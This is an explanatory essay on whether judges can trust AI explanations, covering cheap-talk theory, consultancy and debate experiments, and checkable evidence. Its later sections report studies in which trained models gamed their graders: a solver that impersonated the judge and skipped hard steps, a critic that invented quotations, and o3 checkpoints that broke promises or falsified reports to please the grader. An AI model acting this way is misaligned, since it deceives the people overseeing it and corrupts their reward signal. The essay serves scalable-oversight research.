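Fudenberg and Liang assume a more hostile AI than one that only wants its answer accepted. In the engineer's case, an AI that wanted to do harm would endorse only wrong answers and withdraw correct ones. The judge could then act on endorsements only if h were at least 12/19 (about 0.63), compared with 0.42 for an AI that only wants acceptance. Fudenberg and Liang's worst case also assumes that the unknown link between attributes and treatment is as unfavourable as possible. They leave partial alignment and repeated decisions to later work.

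They also point to a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, in which a principal tests an AI without revealing which tasks are tests. If the AI has imperfect recall and the principal can run enough tests, misaligned AIs either reveal themselves or behave well to avoid detection. This would let the judge raise h, or at least learn its value.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) draws a related distinction between delegating every decision to an agent and delegating only certain kinds. When values differ, delegating every decision requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating only certain kinds can be rational with moderate misalignment, if the agent is sufficiently better informed than the person delegating. But the extra information doesn't help if the agent's choice doesn't depend on it. If the engineer delegates to a model that always chooses acceptance, she loses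 0.5 per answer on average, however accurately the model can identify wrong answers.

Economists have also begun to ask where AI systems' objectives come from. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) describes two theories in which selection acts on those objectives. Ely and Szentes (2025) treat AI as software that spreads under natural selection, and Chassang (2026) asks whether alignment with human welfare survives among interacting agents. In such theories, h would depend on which systems spread, and a judge could not assume it stays constant.

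### Comparing answers

A model that cannot credibly claim that a single answer is correct may still be able to credibly identify the best of several. Suppose the engineer already knows that the program damages files and has two proposed explanations of the fault, each requiring a different repair. There is a 0.9 chance that exactly one explanation is correct and a 0.1 chance that neither is. Before the model sends any message, each explanation has a 0.45 chance of being correct, so the engineer rejects both.

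The model knows which explanation, if any, is correct. It wants the engineer to accept one but does not care which. If it names the correct one whenever there is one, and picks at random otherwise, the named explanation has a posterior probability of 0.9 of being correct. The engineer accepts it and gains 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average. The model has no reason to name the other explanation, because the engineer would accept that one just as readily.

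The 0.9 comes from what the engineer already believed about the list. If the engineer had thought there was only a 0.7 chance that one of the two explanations was correct, naming one would raise its probability to 0.7, and the engineer would still reject it. The model can tell the engineer which explanation is better, but not whether it is good enough to accept.

Even on a yes-or-no question, a model could in principle simply give the true answer if it gained equally from persuading the engineer that the program damages files or that it does not. In the original case, though, the model gains only if the engineer accepts that the program damages files. On an open-ended question, a model may also know that its answer is wrong without having a better one to offer.

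Chakraborty and Harbaugh developed the general theory of such comparisons. In one of their examples, which Wolitzky works through with numbers, a seller has two products. Each product's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the value of buying nothing. The seller wants a sale but does not care which product it sells. By saying which product is better, the seller raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and the buyer's average payoff from 0.625 to about 0.72.

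Comparisons can work even when the sender has a favourite. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a news network that knows how serious two scandals are and wants its audience to think both are serious, but cares four times as much about the first. If the audience took the network's word for which scandal was more serious, the network would always name the first. The audience can correct for this by treating "the first scandal is serious" as weaker evidence than "the second is serious". Suppose each scandal's seriousness is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With the right discount, the first message raises the audience's estimate for the first scandal from 0.5 to 0.56, while the second message raises its estimate for the second scandal from 0.5 to 0.74. Each message also lowers the estimate for the other scandal, and the network does equally well with either message.

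A discount of this kind always exists when there are at least two dimensions and the sender's preferences are continuous and known. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008) explain why one dimension is not enough in *Clearly Biased Experts*, an earlier version of the paper. With two scandals, a line separates the states that lead to each message. Rotating the line half a turn swaps the two messages, so at some angle the sender must be indifferent between them. With one dimension, a point separates the states, and wherever it lies, a sender who wants a higher estimate prefers the message for the upper part.

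If the judge's decision depends only on whether a particular answer is correct, the only relevant dimension is the probability that it is correct. This remains true even if the model admits a minor weakness in its explanation while praising its other features.

### Weakening good news

*Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that a sender with fixed preferences can gain credibility by making its most favourable message less informative. Its example is a think tank advising a lawmaker, who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or do nothing. Exactly one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker passes a reform only if it has at least a 3/4 chance of being good. The think tank's payoff is 2 if reform 2 passes, 1 if reform 1 passes and 0 if neither does.

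If the lawmaker believed every recommendation, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. In the equilibrium that Lipnowski and Ravid construct, it recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and one third of the time when reform 1 is good. A recommendation for reform 2 is then right with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4. This leaves the lawmaker indifferent, and it passes reform 2 half the time it is recommended. A recommendation for reform 1 is always right, so the lawmaker always follows it. Both recommendations are worth 1 to the think tank, so it has no reason to deviate.

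Wolitzky gives the lawmaker 1/3 for a good reform and −1 for a bad one, which makes the advice worth 1/9 to the lawmaker, compared with 1/3 for fully honest advice. All of the 1/9 comes from the recommendation the think tank likes less. The think tank's recommendation of reform 2 is worth nothing on average, because it only just persuades the lawmaker.

This method needs an outcome between the sender's best and worst. The think tank can weaken its case for reform 2 until that message is worth no more to the think tank than a credible recommendation of reform 1. When the judge can only accept or reject a single answer, the model's unfavourable message leads to rejection and is worth 0 to the model. The favourable message must then also be worth 0, so the judge must reject after that too. Lipnowski and Ravid confirm that when there is only one reform, neither side can do better than with no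 information.

Their general theorem also shows this. A sender can get a given payoff above what it gets from silence only if some way of revealing information would give it at least that payoff after every message. The engineer's posteriors must average 0.7, so at least one message leaves the posterior below 0.8, which leads to rejection and a payoff of 0.

A model that could commit in advance to a rule for endorsing answers would do much better. It could endorse every correct answer and 7/12 of the wrong ones, which makes the posterior probability that an endorsed answer is correct exactly 0.8. If the judge accepts when indifferent, the judge accepts 87.5% of the model's answers. The judge's average payoff is still 0, so a binding rule chosen by the model need not help the judge.

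### How fragile the exceptions are

The comparisons and the think tank's recommendations depend on the sender being exactly indifferent between messages. In the repair example, the model names the correct explanation only because it gains nothing by naming another. If training has left it with a slight preference for one repair, perhaps because graders liked similar ones, it will recommend that repair whether or not the explanation behind it is correct.

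The judge could offset a known preference by accepting the favoured repair slightly less often, but can't do this precisely if the preference is private. A model then recommends the first repair if it favours that repair more than the judge has allowed for, and otherwise recommends the second. The judge therefore learns about the model's preference from the message, but nothing about which explanation is correct.

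Diehl and Kuzmics (2013), in *The (non-) robustness of influential cheap talk equilibria*, prove that in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's game, only babbling equilibria survive any small uncertainty of this kind. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, extends the result to games with finitely many states and actions, apart from special cases.

Chakraborty and Harbaugh had argued that their equilibria are robust, but they considered different kinds of uncertainty. In one test, the sender very probably has exactly the expected preferences. In another, there are fewer possible sets of preferences than dimensions. Neither assumption fits a trained model well. Nobody can state a model's preferences exactly, so it is safer to assume that every model differs a little from what the judge expects.

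A slight concern for the judge's interests can restore some of these equilibria. Suppose the think tank gets an extra 0.02 whenever a good reform passes. The lawmaker now follows 51% of recommendations for reform 2. When reform 1 is good, both recommendations are worth 1.02 to the think tank, so it can still recommend reform 2 a third of the time. When reform 2 is good, recommending it is worth about 1.03 and recommending reform 1 is worth 1, so the think tank strictly prefers to tell the truth. Private tastes weaker than this concern no longer overturn the equilibrium.

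*Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) shows that in games with two states, the sender's best equilibrium payoff always survives some slight dependence of the sender's preferences on the state, but many other equilibria do not. In the think-tank game, of the sender payoffs from 0 to 1, only 0 and 1 survive. These tests assume that the receiver has no private information. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) finds that some equilibria also break down when the receiver has even a little, such as an engineer's hunch about the code.

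Sympathy for the judge can also make communication worse. Barton describes a salesperson who can persuade the buyer only if the buyer runs some risk of a costly mistake. A salesperson who cares slightly about the buyer won't cause that mistake, so the only possible outcome is babbling, where messages carry no information.

A slight concern for accuracy has no effect when the judge simply accepts or rejects a single answer. If the model gained 1 from acceptance and lost 0.02 whenever the judge accepted a wrong answer, it would still gain 0.98 by endorsing a wrong answer. It would have a reason to withdraw that answer only if the loss were larger than the gain from acceptance.

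## What one-sided explanations do to judges, and what training against judges does to models

In theory, a judge ignores whatever a model writes if the judge knows that the model's only goal is to have its answer accepted. Researchers can test this with consultancy, an experiment in which one AI, the consultant, argues to a judge for one of two answers. They usually choose the consultant's side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time.

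This gives two benchmarks. A judge who ignores the consultant stays as accurate as before, and a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is right half the time. To improve, the judge has to notice some difference between arguments for right answers and arguments for wrong ones.

### People judging claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people decide whether specific claims about COVID-19 were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Half of the participants held mainstream views on the disease and half held sceptical ones. They answered, exchanged messages with a GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then answered again.

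Judges were right in 61.4% of the 448 sessions before consultancy and in 60.0% afterwards, so on average the consultant made almost no difference to their accuracy, as the theory predicts. But the judges changed their answers in more than a third of the sessions, so they did not ignore the consultant. Slightly more of those changes were for the worse than for the better.

| Consultant's side | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judges who ended on the consultant's side |
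|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same as the consultant's | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Opposite | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Same as the consultant's | 90 | 81% |
| Wrong | Opposite | 140 | 51% |

When the consultant contradicted them, judges switched to its answer 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. Being persuaded was therefore some evidence that the consultant was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. This was too weak to justify switching, because the judges' first answers in these sessions had been right 140 times and wrong 83 times, odds of 1.7 to 1. After hearing the consultant, judges were right 131 times, 9 fewer than if they had all kept their first answers.

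Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o reference articles to cite, so the arguments were not pure cheap talk, and even the ratio of 1.5 may be partly due to evidence.

Accuracy fell from 63.4% to about 56% among judges with mainstream views but rose from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, was 0.335 after consultancy. Lower scores are better, and someone who always stated 50% would score 0.25.

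In another 448 sessions, a second copy of GPT-4o argued the opposite side. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, and the Brier score was 0.231. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates.

### Judges with more to lose

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the arguments.

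Judges' accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75% after consultancy, a difference well within chance, and rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. The judges who saw debates started ten points lower and had more room to improve, so the final figures are a fairer comparison than the gains.

The consultancy figures cannot show whether these judges believed the consultant. Their accuracy started close to 50%, and a judge who believed every word would also have ended at 50%. Credulity measurably lowers accuracy only when the judge already knows enough to do better than chance.

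The harm is visible in AI judges, which knew more about these topics. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of the questions correctly on its own and 76.6% after hearing a consultant. Carro and colleagues also tried adding a general belief about the topic to the judge's prompt. After consultancy, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true and rose from 11% to 21% when the belief was false. Both figures moved towards 50%, as expected if the judge tends to defer to a consultant who argues for a randomly chosen side.

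Debate did not reliably protect the AI judges either. With no belief in the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When Claude Sonnet 4 had a false belief in its prompt, debate further entrenched the belief, lowering accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1%. Results from AI judges, which most of the experiments on training use, may therefore be a poor guide to what people would do.

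### Hidden and visible source texts

In some earlier experiments, consultancy appeared to help judges a good deal. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The consultants, mostly university debaters, had the full story and could show the judge short extracts, which the software certified as genuine. The judges' accuracy rose from about 50% to 74%. It reached 84% when two people debated instead.

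In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) repeated this with GPT-4-Turbo in place of the human experts. People answered 60% of the questions correctly without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate.

The certified quotations were verifiable evidence, so these gains are consistent with the result that cheap talk from a model with a stake in the answer is worthless. Khan and colleagues note that without such quotations, someone defending a wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

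Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared how AI judges did on nine kinds of task. In some tasks, only the consultant had the source article. In others, such as mathematics and logic problems, the judge saw everything the consultant saw, so the consultant could contribute only arguments. Judges did worse with a consultant than with a debate in every kind of task, and on questions about images they also did worse with a consultant than alone. Debate clearly improved on answering alone only when the article was hidden from the judge, and most judges did better still when they read the article themselves. Much of the benefit in the earlier studies therefore probably came from the extracts.

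A more skilful consultant can make a judge less accurate. In Michael and colleagues' study, people arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4, which was then bad at defending wrong answers, did so 13% of the time. Khan and colleagues made their consultants more persuasive by having them write up to 16 drafts and using a second model to pick the most convincing. Judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

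Accuracy can also overstate how well a judge did. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge had put on the right answer, and subtracted 0.05 for every extra round. After consultancy with human experts, judges were right 74% of the time but scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have scored by stating 50% at the start and stopping. Putting 95% on the wrong answer scores −4.3 before any subtraction, so a few confident mistakes can cancel many correct judgments. The same can happen to the engineer deciding whether to abandon the compression program.

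### Letting the consultant choose its side

Forcing a consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. When the consultant in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study chose its own answer, it was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the questions with images. A judge who always believed it would have been right just as often. Kenton and colleagues accept that splitting the consultant's assignments evenly between right and wrong answers makes consultancy an easy baseline for debate to beat.

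Michael and colleagues chose the even split because it gives the judge the same prior as in a debate and represents a worst case of training on human ratings. In that case, raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, and the model learns only to sound truthful.

In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it prefers. Kenton and colleagues tested this using only those of their existing sessions in which the consultant's assigned side matched the answer it gave when asked directly. The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

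Suppose a judge follows such a consultant 90% of the time, whatever the truth, and the consultant is right 84% of the time. The judge is then right in

0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.77

of the cases. This is far above 50%, but all of it comes from the consultant's own accuracy. The judge would do better to skip the arguments and accept every answer, which would be right 84% of the time. Open consultancy answers the complaint about the even split, but with judges like these it makes the explanation redundant.

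The open version has another advantage if right answers are easier to defend than wrong ones. A model trained only to convince would then learn to defend right answers, so the judge could learn something from its choice of side. But if the judge finds a good defence of a wrong answer just as convincing, training gives the model no reason to prefer the right side. Kenton and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle whether training would have this effect, because their consultant hadn't been trained to win arguments and its earlier training had encouraged honesty. The 84% therefore shows how often a fairly honest model is right, and a model trained at length to persuade might choose differently.

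### How training for approval creates a conflict of interest

In the experiments described so far, the model was prompted to persuade. Training can have a similar effect without anyone asking for persuasion. In reinforcement learning, each of a model's outputs receives a score, called a reward, and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward comes from people's ratings, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when it comes from another AI's. Both methods reward the rater's approval, which depends only partly on whether the output is correct.

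Suppose a model is right seven times in ten, and the rater approves 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The model wins approval for

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

of its answers. If it learned to get eight in ten right, that would rise to 0.78. If it instead learned to defend its wrong answers as convincingly as its right ones, it would rise to 0.90, without a single additional correct answer. Learning more mathematics, say, may be hard, while learning what impresses the rater may be easy.

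The change matters to anyone who relies on the model's explanations. Explanations that convince the engineer of 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are worth 0.27 per answer, as in the table at the start. Once they convince her of 90% of wrong answers too, she loses 0.45 per answer if she still accepts whatever convinces her.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), the best-known early study of this effect on people, compared how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. After RLHF, the rate at which they accepted wrong outputs rose by 24% on questions about long texts and by 18% on programming tasks. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of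 the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. The original figures are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training.

### Training a model against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct, and the share of favourable votes was the model's reward. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

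The judge did not change during training. On its own, it solved about 67% of the problems kept out of the training set. The model started slightly below that and soon passed it, so the judge was then overseeing a model more capable than itself.

At first, the model's reward and accuracy both rose. Accuracy then fell from a peak of 72.6%, while the reward kept rising. Kenton and colleagues also found that the judge's verdicts became steadily less informative throughout, as measured by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts have no relation to the truth.

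The model won votes by writing its solutions in an authoritative tone, skipping difficult steps and sometimes declaring that the problem was flawed. It also inserted comments written as if by the judge or another participant. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all at 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

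A judge who followed Bayes' rule would have noticed that a convincing solution was now weak evidence of a correct answer and would have stopped approving, so the model would have gained nothing from its tricks. This judge could not adapt, so the model kept being rewarded for them, and its answers got worse along with its explanations. With babbling, by contrast, the judge learns nothing, but the answers do not get worse.

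On real tasks with no answer key, the developers would miss the fall in accuracy and see only the rising reward, which looks like progress.

Kenton and colleagues also tried two simpler remedies that kept a single model. When the model had to set out its solution in numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower than in the original set-up and then fell quickly. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster.

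### The same training with a critic

In the other main arm of the experiment, the model wrote a solution and then, in a separate role as critic, a critique of it. The judge read both before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic therefore gained by exposing errors that the solver had an incentive to hide.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer, and the solver stopped posing as the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level instead of collapsing. When the researchers replaced the judge with an answer key, accuracy peaked at 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with perfect feedback. The stability matters more than the small two-point gain over the judge alone, because developers without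 an answer key would not know when to stop training.

Part of that stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the learning rate when they trained the solver and critic together, and only half of each batch went towards improving solutions. But the exchange itself also seems to matter. In a test with a weakened judge, which could not reason before it voted and had to keep its response under fifty words, the solver learned to exploit the judge very quickly when there was no critic. The judge's verdicts worsened more slowly with a critique, and more slowly still when the solver could reply to it.

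The critic had its own incentive and also exploited the judge. Without a length limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every case because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues capped its critiques at 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, debate training would probably teach models to exploit the judge by default. Against the weakened judge, the critic also invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

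Instructions had little effect by the end of training. The standard prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but later it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic told to attack. In another run, the prompt told the solver to give wrong answers. The solver did so at first, but correct answers won more votes, so it learned to ignore the prompt and its accuracy rose to about the usual peak. A judge trying to work out a model's incentives may learn more from its training rewards than from its prompt.

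### Models that side with their grader

A model trained against a judge may pick up habits that happen to win that judge's approval. It may also learn a more general strategy of working out what a judge wants and providing it, in which case it would adapt its behaviour to each new judge.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a long reinforcement-learning run that did not include safety training. A model that serves its developers and a model that serves its grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made the grader's rewards conflict with what the developers wanted.

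The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. They used documents instead of a prompt because a capable model might recognise a prompt as a test and answer accordingly.

Each copy then received a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but could not finish without using it. The version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over training. A second test, in which the model could succeed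 only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Later versions sided more with the grader against users or against OpenAI's leadership. The change was much smaller when the documents set users against the leadership, so the shift seems specific to the grader. The researchers concluded that later versions just being better at absorbing the documents could not explain the trend.

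The increase was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others. Both sets of documents made the early version much less likely to break its promise, so they may also have had side effects. Because the run left out safety training, the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

None of these tests involved explaining an answer. But if a model keeps or breaks a promise according to what it thinks the grader rewards, it might well adjust its explanations in the same way. This would undermine the obvious way to estimate a model's honesty, which is to test it on questions whose answers the judge already knows. If the model recognises such questions and expects the judge to reward honesty on them, it will admit its mistakes there, and the judge will overestimate its honesty on questions nobody can check.

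### When an explanation is worse than none

Real judges, like the students in Cai and Wang's experiment, sometimes do worse when they read an explanation, even though they could ignore it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it supports. In the study, 589 people rated how true 20 statements were, before and after feedback from an AI. Some participants saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw an explanation.

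When the verdict on a news headline was wrong, adding an explanation pushed people further from the truth than the verdict alone did. Explanations for wrong verdicts were also more persuasive than honest explanations. People gave less credit to explanations that did not logically support the verdict, but a capable model can avoid giving such explanations. A reflective temperament did not reliably protect people from being misled.

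How much credulity would cost the engineer can be estimated from the COVID-19 experiment. The engineer starts out rejecting the answer, so the closest comparison is with the judges whose first answer was the opposite of the consultant's. They gave way to 75% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. An engineer who was equally easy to persuade would get, on average,

0.7 × 0.75 − 1.2 × 0.51 = −0.09

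per answer, compared with 0 for rejecting every answer unread. People might be more careful when a mistake is four times as expensive, and the participants in that experiment had no such stakes. To break even while still accepting 75% of the right answers, the engineer would have to accept no more than 44% of the wrong ones.

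## How checkable evidence can force full disclosure

An engineer who is as easy to persuade as the participants in the COVID-19 experiment is worse off reading the model's assurances, because people also find arguments for wrong answers convincing. A file that the compression program damages can't mislead the engineer in this way, because no such file exists when the answer is wrong. The model can still choose whether to show such a file. Grossman and Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, a model that wants the judge to rely on its answer will show everything it has, because the judge assumes that anything left out is unfavorable.

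In Grossman's example, a seller offers a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. The seller may say nothing, or say "at least three", but may not lie. A buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have gained by saying so. A buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers therefore pay for the smallest number consistent with what the seller says, and the seller can do no better than state the true number.

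### Four answers of different quality

Suppose the quality of the model's answer is the probability that it is correct, and that this is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. The judge chooses how much to rely on the answer, as the engineer chose what share of the records to move, and sets that level equal to the answer's expected quality. The model knows the quality, can prove it without giving anything up, and always wants the judge to rely on the answer more.

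If the model never disclosed anything, the judge would expect an answer to have the average quality, 0.5. A model with an answer of quality 0.8 would then gain by proving its quality. Once the judge expects this, the judge infers that a silent model's answer has one of the three lower qualities, which average 0.4, so a model with an answer of quality 0.6 also gains by proving its quality.

| Qualities that stay silent | What silence is worth | Who gains by disclosing |
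|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | nobody |

The rows are steps in the judge's reasoning, not rounds of conversation. The model can work through the same steps before it writes anything, so it discloses in its only message. Only a model with quality 0.2 gains nothing by disclosing, and if it stays silent, the judge infers that its quality is 0.2.

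Milgrom's proof is shorter and also covers vague messages such as "at least 0.4". In equilibrium, the judge never relies on an answer less than its quality warrants, because the model could always prove the exact quality. The judge's reliance must also average 0.5 across the four qualities, because a judge who follows Bayes' rule is right on average. The qualities 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 already average 0.5, so relying on any answer more than its quality warrants would push the average above 0.5, and reliance must therefore equal quality for every answer.

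Full disclosure doesn't require goodwill from the model. The judge's average reliance on the model is 0.5 whether the model always discloses or never does, so the model gains nothing overall from disclosing. It discloses a quality of 0.4 only because the judge would rely on it less if it stayed silent. The judge does benefit, because full disclosure reduces its mean squared error from 0.05 to zero.

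Grossman chose the conditions most favorable to concealment. The seller is a monopolist, and its customers have never dealt with it before and never will again. They still can't be misled, because they reason from what the seller stands to gain rather than from its past sales. A judge facing cheap talk from a model whose only goal is acceptance has to estimate how likely the model is to be honest, which is hard. When claims can be checked, the judge needs to know only that the model's goal is more reliance and what the model could have proved.

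Babbling is also less plausible when reports can be checked. Milgrom found an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. But he considered it unreasonable, since a buyer who has precise, true information would use it. He therefore required the buyer to respond sensibly to every possible report, including unexpected ones. Under this stricter condition, called sequential equilibrium, the salesman always discloses everything relevant to the purchase.

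### No proof, no acceptance

The engineer in the earlier example can only accept or reject an answer, with a prior of 0.7 that it is correct and an acceptance threshold of 0.8. Suppose that every correct answer has a proof that the model can always find and the engineer can check, and that no wrong answer has one. If the engineer accepts only answers that come with a proof, the model will show one whenever its answer is correct and will be unable to when it is wrong. She then accepts every correct answer, seven in ten on average, and rejects the rest. Her average payoff is 0.7, the most that any explanation could give her.

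Under cheap talk, the model's preference for acceptance made its assurances useless to the engineer. With checkable evidence, the same preference gives the model a reason to hand over the proof.

The engineer doesn't need to commit to this rule in advance, because at the prior of 0.7 she would reject an unproved answer anyway. At a prior of 0.9, however, the rule is no longer the only equilibrium. If she accepts answers without proof, the model has no need to show proofs. If it never shows any, a missing proof gives her no information, and she is right to accept. She then gets 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 on average, although proofs would have given her 0.9. She can reach the better equilibrium by insisting on proof. Once the model expects her to reject unproved answers, it proves every correct one, and she is right to reject the rest.

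The four-quality example has no such second equilibrium, because any rise in the judge's estimate brings the model more reliance. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, explain that the classical result depends on this kind of incentive. Whenever several types of sender give the same message, at least one of them strictly gains by proving its type instead. They study settings where full disclosure never brings the sender a strict gain. For example, if a buyer proved to a monopolist exactly how much a product was worth to her, the monopolist would charge her that much. Full disclosure is still possible in such settings, but so are partial disclosure and complete silence.

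### How strict the standard of proof should be

So far we have assumed that the model knows from the start whether its answer is correct. A real model can also choose how carefully to check its work, and the judge may not see what checks it ran. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a sender who privately decides what to find out and then reports to the receiver, with limits on what it can misreport.

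Suppose first that the model can prove how strong its evidence is, whatever the strength, and that the engineer accepts an answer whenever the evidence raises her confidence in it to 0.8. The model can then choose a lenient test that passes every correct answer and as many wrong ones as possible while a pass still raises her confidence to 0.8. By proving each pass, the model shares everything it found out, but it deliberately chose a test that would limit what it found out. It wins acceptance as often as if it had committed in advance to a rule for endorsing answers, and the engineer again gains nothing on average.

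Now suppose that only conclusive proof counts as evidence, and that the engineer treats anything weaker as a mere assurance. The engineer then accepts an answer only if the model proves it correct. The model can do this for 70% of its answers, and the engineer gets the full 0.7. Escudé proves that such arrangements, in which only the very best news is credible, are the best ones for the receiver.

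This is a stronger argument for "no proof, no acceptance" than the engineer's fear of wrong answers. But it assumes that Escudé's sender can learn anything, including the truth, without effort. If many correct answers have no conclusive proof, or the model would need too much computation to find one, a judge who follows the strict rule rejects all of those answers. The judge may then do better by accepting weaker evidence, provided the judge, not the model, chooses the test.

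### What full disclosure depends on

The result in its simplest form rests on seven assumptions:

1. The model always has the evidence. The judge can hold silence against a model only if a model with a better answer could have spoken. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes a common finding of later work: unraveling fails when the sender may lack evidence and cannot prove that it lacks it.
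2. Showing the evidence is free. Grossman warned that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly.
3. The judge can check the evidence cheaply. In one of Grossman's examples, a patient might need four years of medical training to follow a doctor's account of research on ulcers.
4. Nobody can fake the evidence.
5. The model's preferences run one way, so that it always wants the judge to think better of its answer.
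6. The judge is sceptical. A judge who took silence to mean average quality would give a model with a poor answer every reason to keep quiet.
7. The judge can respond by degrees. As the engineer with a prior of 0.9 shows, a judge who can only accept or reject may have to insist on proof.

Milgrom also points out that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A judge who cannot verify this may see only the favourable part of the evidence.

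In Kartik's game, where lying is possible but penalized, the equilibria approach full disclosure as the penalty grows, although some of the highest types always send the same message. So evidence that is very hard to fake is nearly as good as evidence that is impossible to fake, except at the top of the scale, where the judge most wants to separate excellent answers from good ones.

### Models with other preferences

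The assumption that the model always gains from more reliance is stronger than necessary. *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) replaces it with a condition that covers many more games. Draw an arrow from one state to another whenever a model in the first state would gain by convincing the judge that it was in the second. For each message, the judge looks for a worst case, which is a state that could have produced the message and has no arrow pointing to it from any other state that could have produced it. If the judge always assumes the worst case, the model gains nothing by being vague.

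Every message has a worst case as long as the arrows never form a loop. For the apple seller, all the arrows point from fewer apples to more, so the worst case is the smallest number that fits the label.

Full disclosure also requires a message for each state that rules out every other state in which the sender would want to claim this one. The message need not prove the state exactly. For a box of six apples, "at least six apples" is enough because it rules out every box with fewer. An AI model can therefore certify a minimum, which is often easier than producing an exact measurement.

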